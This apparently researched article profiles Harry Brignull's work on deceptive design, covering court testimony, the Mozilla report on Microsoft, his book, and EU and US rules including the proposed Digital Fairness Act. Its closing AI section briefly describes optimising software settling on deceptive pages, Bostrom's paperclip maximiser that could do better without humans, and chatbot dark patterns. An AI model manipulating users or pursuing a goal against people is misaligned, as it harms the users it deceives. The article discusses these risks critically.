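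In a dispute that did not involve Brignull, Judge John Chun ruled in August 2025 that Craig Rosenberg, an expert for Amazon, could not testify at the upcoming trial of the FTC's dark patterns case against the company (Swift, 2025, *Amazon loses 'dark patterns' expert in approaching trial against US FTC*). Chun considered Rosenberg's opinions on dark patterns "insufficiently reliable" because they had no methodological basis. He allowed another Amazon expert, Ronald Wilcox, to present a consumer survey because he found its methods reliable and widely accepted.

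The ruling leaves room for evidence other than surveys. Gunawan and colleagues point to earlier American cases, including a 2014 FTC case against Amazon, in which an expert witness assessed interfaces against established usability principles. But even an experienced reviewer is open to challenge if they can't explain how they got from the screen to the conclusion. Brignull's list of types gives a reviewer some structure, although the researchers who tried to apply it in 2018 found that the categories overlapped, which an opposing lawyer could use against the reviewer.

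No judge in Brignull's three named cases excluded his evidence because of poor methods, but that is a limited endorsement. In one case, Breyer relied on his opinion and the appeal judges considered it irrelevant. The other two cases settled. His biographies name no later case, but they don't claim to be complete, and an expert's report may never become public if the dispute settles early.

### Microsoft and the Mozilla report

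Brignull has also investigated Microsoft outside court. His Mozilla Foundation profile lists *Over the Edge: The Use of Design Tactics to Undermine Browser Choice*, published in January 2024, as his latest research. Mozilla commissioned independent experts to examine Microsoft's operating systems, web browser and search engine. They concluded that the company repeatedly used harmful design patterns to influence its users and undermine its competitors.

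Microsoft is in an unusually strong position to do this because people who want another browser on a Windows computer have to download it and make it their default using software that Microsoft controls. The company can put a message or an extra step in their way at each point. Unlike a hidden charge, these obstacles may cost users no money, but they take customers from a rival company.

Mozilla, which funded the report, makes the Firefox browser, a competitor to Microsoft's Edge, so it stood to gain if regulators or the public turned against the practices in the report. That is no reason to dismiss the findings, because other people can check the same screens. Mozilla's interest matters more for the choice of subject. Apple and Google also supply both an operating system and a browser, and a study of Microsoft alone can't show whether its conduct is worse than theirs.

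### Contact with regulators

Brignull has influenced regulators, but his official Deceptive Patterns profile, his CV and his Mozilla profile list no post with one. The Deceptive Patterns profile describes him as an expert witness who also offers consulting. The closest link to a regulator in these biographies is the FTC case, in which he was a witness, not an appointed policy adviser.

Most of his influence has come through other people's use of his work. According to the official profile, his concepts now appear in European and Californian law, and the Mozilla profile lists the Norwegian Consumer Council among the organisations that have used or cited him. To study how regulators prove their cases, Gunawan and colleagues started with the collection of decisions on his website. He has also explained the subject to the public, for example in a 2022 interview about the EU's Digital Services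 Act for the German television programme Galileo.

Brignull's colleague Mark Leiser, a specialist in law and regulation who joined the website's team, presented research in 2023 and 2024 to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, its Dutch counterpart and EU consumer protection authorities, according to Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Mark Leiser*.

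## What does "Deceptive Patterns" argue, and what has Brignull done since?

Brignull published his book *Deceptive Patterns* on 1 August 2023 through his own company, Testimonium Ltd, a name he also uses for his expert witness work. He was still working for the pensions firm Smart at the time, according to Boye & Co's *The shadowy world of deceptive design*.

The book begins with the nature of deception and how the design industry works. Its second part covers the strategies behind deceptive designs, and its fifth, *Stamping out deceptive patterns*, covers remedies. Brignull wrote mainly for people who work in tech, but the book also has material for psychologists, ethicists and lawyers. He warns that it is not a legal text, though he does suggest subpoenaing the product manager, who should know why a design exists and how much money it makes. Chapter numbers differ between editions, so titles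 are a safer guide. "The rise of deceptive patterns" is Chapter 3 in print but Chapter 2 on the web, where the introduction has no number.

Brignull describes eight strategies, building on the work of Colin Gray's team at Purdue. Companies can exploit the limits of people's eyesight, for example with pale text, or of their comprehension, with long-winded terms. They can exploit biased judgement, expectations about what a button will do, emotions such as guilt, or addiction. They can also wear people down or put a compulsory step in their way. Brignull's example of a compulsory step is London Gatwick Airport, where travellers have to walk through a long, winding shop to get from security to the departure lounge.

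The studies he cites for these effects vary in size but reach similar conclusions. In an experiment with 40 people, consent to tracking rose by up to 23 percent when researchers removed the "Reject all" button from the first page of a cookie pop-up. In a test by Chile's consumer agency with more than 70,000 people, making refusal the default raised the share who refused cookies by 86 percentage points. A default can also produce consent that means little. Countries that presume consent to organ donation have very high consent rates on paper, but hospital staff usually ask the family anyway, because nobody knows what the dead person wanted.

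The book has few independent reviews. The regulatory news service MLex called it a "fascinating, maddening guide" in the headline of *On the Shelf*, and a reader on a book-reviewing site gave it five stars in borgbookcollective's *Exposes the tricks Big Tech (and others) play*. The warmest praise, from the usability author Steve Krug, is on the book's sales page. The more useful objections come from people arguing about the law, and concern Brignull's remedies more than his account of the problem.

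### Why deceptive patterns spread

Deception is much older than the web, so Brignull explains why it became so common there. He begins with the cost of watching people. A shop that wanted to study its customers had to pay researchers to observe them with clipboards. A website needs only a snippet of code to record what every visitor does, and visitors worry less because they don't feel watched.

Easier measurement also makes experiments easier to run. Early in the twentieth century, advertisers ran A/B tests by printing different coupons in newspapers and counting by hand the ones that came back. A high-street shop can't rearrange its shelves for every other customer, but a website can tell half its visitors that 20 people are looking at an item and the other half that only two are left. Its owner can then use software to see which message sold more, even if neither is true.

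Brignull thinks deceptive versions typically win these tests because persuasive text convinces some visitors, and a pre-ticked box catches others who weren't convinced but didn't notice it.

Targets then make the winning version hard to remove. Managers choose a number, such as sign-ups, and tie bonuses and promotions to it. Some companies rank their staff and dismiss the lowest performers. An employee whose visa or healthcare depends on the job is in a poor position to argue for a more honest page that makes less money. Competitors copy a trick when they see a company profit from it for years without penalty.

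This explanation has the advantage of not requiring anyone to act maliciously. Brignull doesn't try to measure the steps separately, though, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. He also gives little evidence for his claim that things have become "a lot worse" since 2010. Deceptive Patterns mentions a tip line that passes users' complaints to policymakers, but that could equally be because more people now recognise the tricks. The 2019 count of shopping websites covered only one point in time, so it can't establish a trend either.

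### Why shaming and ethics codes fell short

In 2011 Brignull doubted that regulation would work and hoped publicity would, but he had changed his mind well before "Deceptive Patterns". "When you buy meat from the supermarket, that's regulated," he told the design magazine AIGA Eye on Design, and he thought technology should be regulated too because it had so much power. The article dates from about 2020, since it refers to a US Senate bill of the previous year.

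In *Deceptive Patterns*, Brignull argues that earlier attempts to stop deceptive design have failed. Professional bodies adopted codes of ethics that forbid deceptive patterns, as he had wanted, but the industry generally ignored them. Universities have taught design ethics for years without stopping the practice. In *Our attempts so far have not been successful*, the chapter's web version on deceptive.design, he is just as doubtful about "bright patterns", model designs that treat users fairly. He sees them as more teaching material for people who already know better. He thinks making them compulsory everywhere would stop design from evolving, so he would require them only in a few risky situations, such as taking out a mortgage.

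Brignull objects that shaming tends to miss the best-hidden tricks, because they produce the fewest complaints and some victims who do notice them blame themselves. He still thinks complaints are useful, but his reason has changed since 2010. He now thinks that enough of them may attract a regulator or a law firm.

Brignull is harshest on self-regulation. When EU privacy law began to require clear consent for tracking, the trade body IAB Europe wrote a voluntary standard for consent pop-ups. One pop-up that followed the standard let users agree with one click. To refuse, they had to click "Learn More", then "Manage partners", then open each company on a long list and opt out of it. The Belgian data protection authority eventually found a breach of the law and fined IAB Europe €250,000. The case illustrates Brignull's point about incentives, since the companies selling the pop-ups advertised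 how many people they could get to agree.

### The case for enforcement

Brignull calls deceptive patterns "a rational response to an under-regulated and under-enforced marketplace" in *The crucial role of regulation*, on deceptive.design. He sees the tricks as a by-product of chief executives' desire for growth. He explains how law could change companies' behavior with a risk matrix, a grid on which company lawyers plot how likely a penalty is against how severe it would be. A trick that is unlikely to be caught and carries a small fine falls in the green corner. Higher fines and more frequent enforcement move it out of that corner, until the lawyers advise the company to stop.

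He admits that these grids are most popular in finance, healthcare and energy, and less so in e-commerce. This is a problem for his argument, because so many of his examples come from online shops. He expects companies that ignore legal risk to get into trouble eventually, if the rules are strong enough.

In deceptive.design's *Enforcement challenges*, Brignull compares current enforcement to a spluttering kitchen tap. Agencies lack money and technical staff, and some governments may not want to upset large employers. Broad legal principles can cover new tricks, but someone has to argue every case from the beginning. Companies cooperate only as much as they must. When Brignull asked for data on how many people went from one page to another, he received a spreadsheet with a single number. He agrees with the European consumer organisation BEUC that the law should lighten the burden of proof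 for those bringing cases.

Software could save some of the labour by searching websites for suspicious designs and keeping copies as evidence. But in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, an interview study about how regulators detect dark patterns, Rossi and Parkin (2026) found that many existing tools are not transparent enough for an investigation. To be useful, a tool also has to connect what is on the screen to a specific legal violation.

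Privacy law offers mixed evidence for the whole argument. Brignull credits the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, with ending forms that mix opt-in and opt-out boxes, like Wired's, at least in the EU and the UK. The same law led to the obstructive cookie pop-ups. The results probably differ because a confusing row of tick boxes is easy to recognise and forbid, while companies found many ways to make refusal tedious and regulators were slow to respond.

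### What the law counts as a dark pattern

Brignull's 2010 definition depended on a designer's intention to trick people. The legal definitions that followed look mainly at the effect on the user.

| Source | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Brignull, 2010 | An interface "carefully crafted to trick users into doing things" | No legal force |
| California Privacy Rights Act | An interface with the "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing users' autonomy, decision-making or choice | Privacy |
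| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Deceiving or manipulating users, or otherwise materially impairing their ability to decide freely with the facts | Online platforms, except small firms |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | Any trader with an online interface |

The Digital Services Act's explanatory notes, called recitals, cover practices that distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". Brignull welcomes this in deceptive.design's *Changes afoot in the European Union* because investigators don't have to prove a company's intent. Although recitals aren't binding, Article 25 of the act is. Companies that break the act can be fined up to 6 percent of global turnover, and the largest platforms must assess their own risks and pay for independent audits.

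California's definition is also based on effects but covers only privacy, so it includes a confusing consent form but not a hidden subscription charge. The European act covers more kinds of decision but fewer businesses, because its ban applies only to platforms that publish material for their users, such as marketplaces, app stores and social networks. The ban would generally not apply to a company that sells its own subscription on its own website, as Noom did. Article 25 is also narrower than its broad wording suggests because the act excludes practices that older EU consumer and privacy laws cover.

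### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed to close that gap on 11 November 2026. Its Digital Fairness Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each member state had written into its own law, with one regulation for the whole EU. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two main reasons: the old rules predate subscription services and the trade in users' attention, and the Commission can enforce the rules itself only if the law applies directly.

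Besides the general ban in Article 10, the proposal has a blacklist of ten designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. They include false claims of low stock, extras ticked in advance and nagging pop-ups, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). The list would cover the airline insurance trick from Brignull's first blog post and the kind of repeated requests that his early categories left out. The proposal would also let customers cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks.

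Two provisions of the proposal resemble what Brignull wanted in 2023, when he complained that the EU had updated its existing blacklist only once since 2005 and asked whether faster updates and higher fines would work better. The Commission could add deceptive designs to the list without a new law and fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

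The chance of a fine would still matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion earns an extra €3 million a year from a deceptive checkout. The maximum fine would be €60 million. If the company thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of paying that, the expected cost is €600,000 a year and the trick is still worth using. The trick loses money on average only if the chance rises above 5 percent.

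Critics mostly welcome the proposal but say it doesn't go far enough. The law professor Christoph Busch praises a rule that a free trial can become a paid contract only if the customer confirms it at the end. But he points out in *Digitalregeln* (2026), written with Eßmeyer and colleagues, that the rule doesn't cover trials with a token price, such as one euro. Noom charged some customers $1 for a trial, so the gap matters in practice, although the general ban might still apply to a misleading offer of this kind.

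Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that companies could leave addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling on by default, as long as they provided an off switch. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off for everyone but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that users would be left to avoid manipulation themselves, as happened with cookie pop-ups. Given what Brignull's book reports about defaults, most people would probably never use the switch.

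The proposal's drafting has problems too. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting the Commission update the entire blacklist, including practices outside the digital world. Cristiana Santos, who co-wrote it, has worked on Brignull's website. A post on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes 12 months as a short time for companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces.

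The proposal is also relevant to an older objection, that existing law already covers most dark patterns. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that it often does, but says they spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complicated assessments. The proposed blacklist would spare regulators much of that work. We don't yet know whether it would reduce deception, because Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text.

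### How much of this is Brignull's doing?

The phrase "dark patterns" did reach lawmakers, as Deceptive Patterns claims. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Representative Lisa Blunt Rochester asked the heads of Google, Twitter and Facebook whether they would oppose a ban on manipulative design. She traced dark patterns back to 2010 and defined them as interfaces that "trick people", which is close to Brignull's definition.

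That is good evidence that he supplied the name and helped make the problem visible, but not that he caused the laws. The American and European definitions centre on autonomy and effects, which his 2010 definition did not mention. The Digital Services Act's examples include repeated requests, a category that Gray's team added. In explaining the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission cites its own 2024 review of consumer law, several European Parliament resolutions and instructions from its president. Legislators might well have acted on these complaints under another name, though perhaps later.

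### The website and his present role

As of 2026, Brignull describes himself as the founder of the Deceptive Patterns Initiative and an expert witness, and he also offers consulting. The initiative runs deceptive.design, which now looks more like a legal reference than a list meant to shame companies. Readers can look up a type of deceptive pattern and find the American or European laws it may break, along with cases and the penalties that followed.

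Employees who object to a design at work can now name the law and show what other companies paid, instead of relying on the threat of bad publicity. In the book's epilogue, Brignull calls this "the language of risk and balance sheets". It fits his theory of why companies use the tricks, although he gives no examples of a manager backing down.

Three lawyers, Mark Leiser, Cristiana Santos and Kosha Doshi, made the change possible by bringing expertise in legislation and regulation to the project. In an article on enforcement, Leiser and Santos thank Brignull and Doshi for helping "us" run the database, which suggests that Leiser and Santos had a leading part in it. Deceptive Patterns now lists Leiser in its core team, as a consultant and visiting professor at the Riga Graduate School of Law, and Doshi among its alumni. Leiser is also an expert witness, and his 2025 book, *Dark Patterns, Deceptive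 Design, and the Law*, examines how existing laws fail to deal with deceptive design.

### Artificial intelligence

Brignull's main statements on AI are predictions in his 2023 book. In deceptive.design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, he expects automation to make design teams smaller, leaving fewer colleagues to object to a deceptive pattern. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, which it could do better without humans. The comparison suits his account of A/B testing, because software that writes and tests pages with sign-ups as its only measure of success could settle on a deceptive page that no employee had proposed.

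He also worries about losing the ordinary fairness of a shop where every customer gets the same treatment. deceptive.design's *The risk of a techno-dystopian future* describes customers being constantly monitored and each offered a different deal, for reasons they can't see. The Digital Fairness Act would address only part of this. Its specific ban on harmful personalised pricing covers minors and vulnerable people, and applies only when the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is one of them. The proposal also includes rules to keep consumers in control of AI agents that shop for them.

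In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy organisation, extended the idea of dark patterns to chatbots and listed 37 such patterns. Brignull has no developed public position on chatbots.
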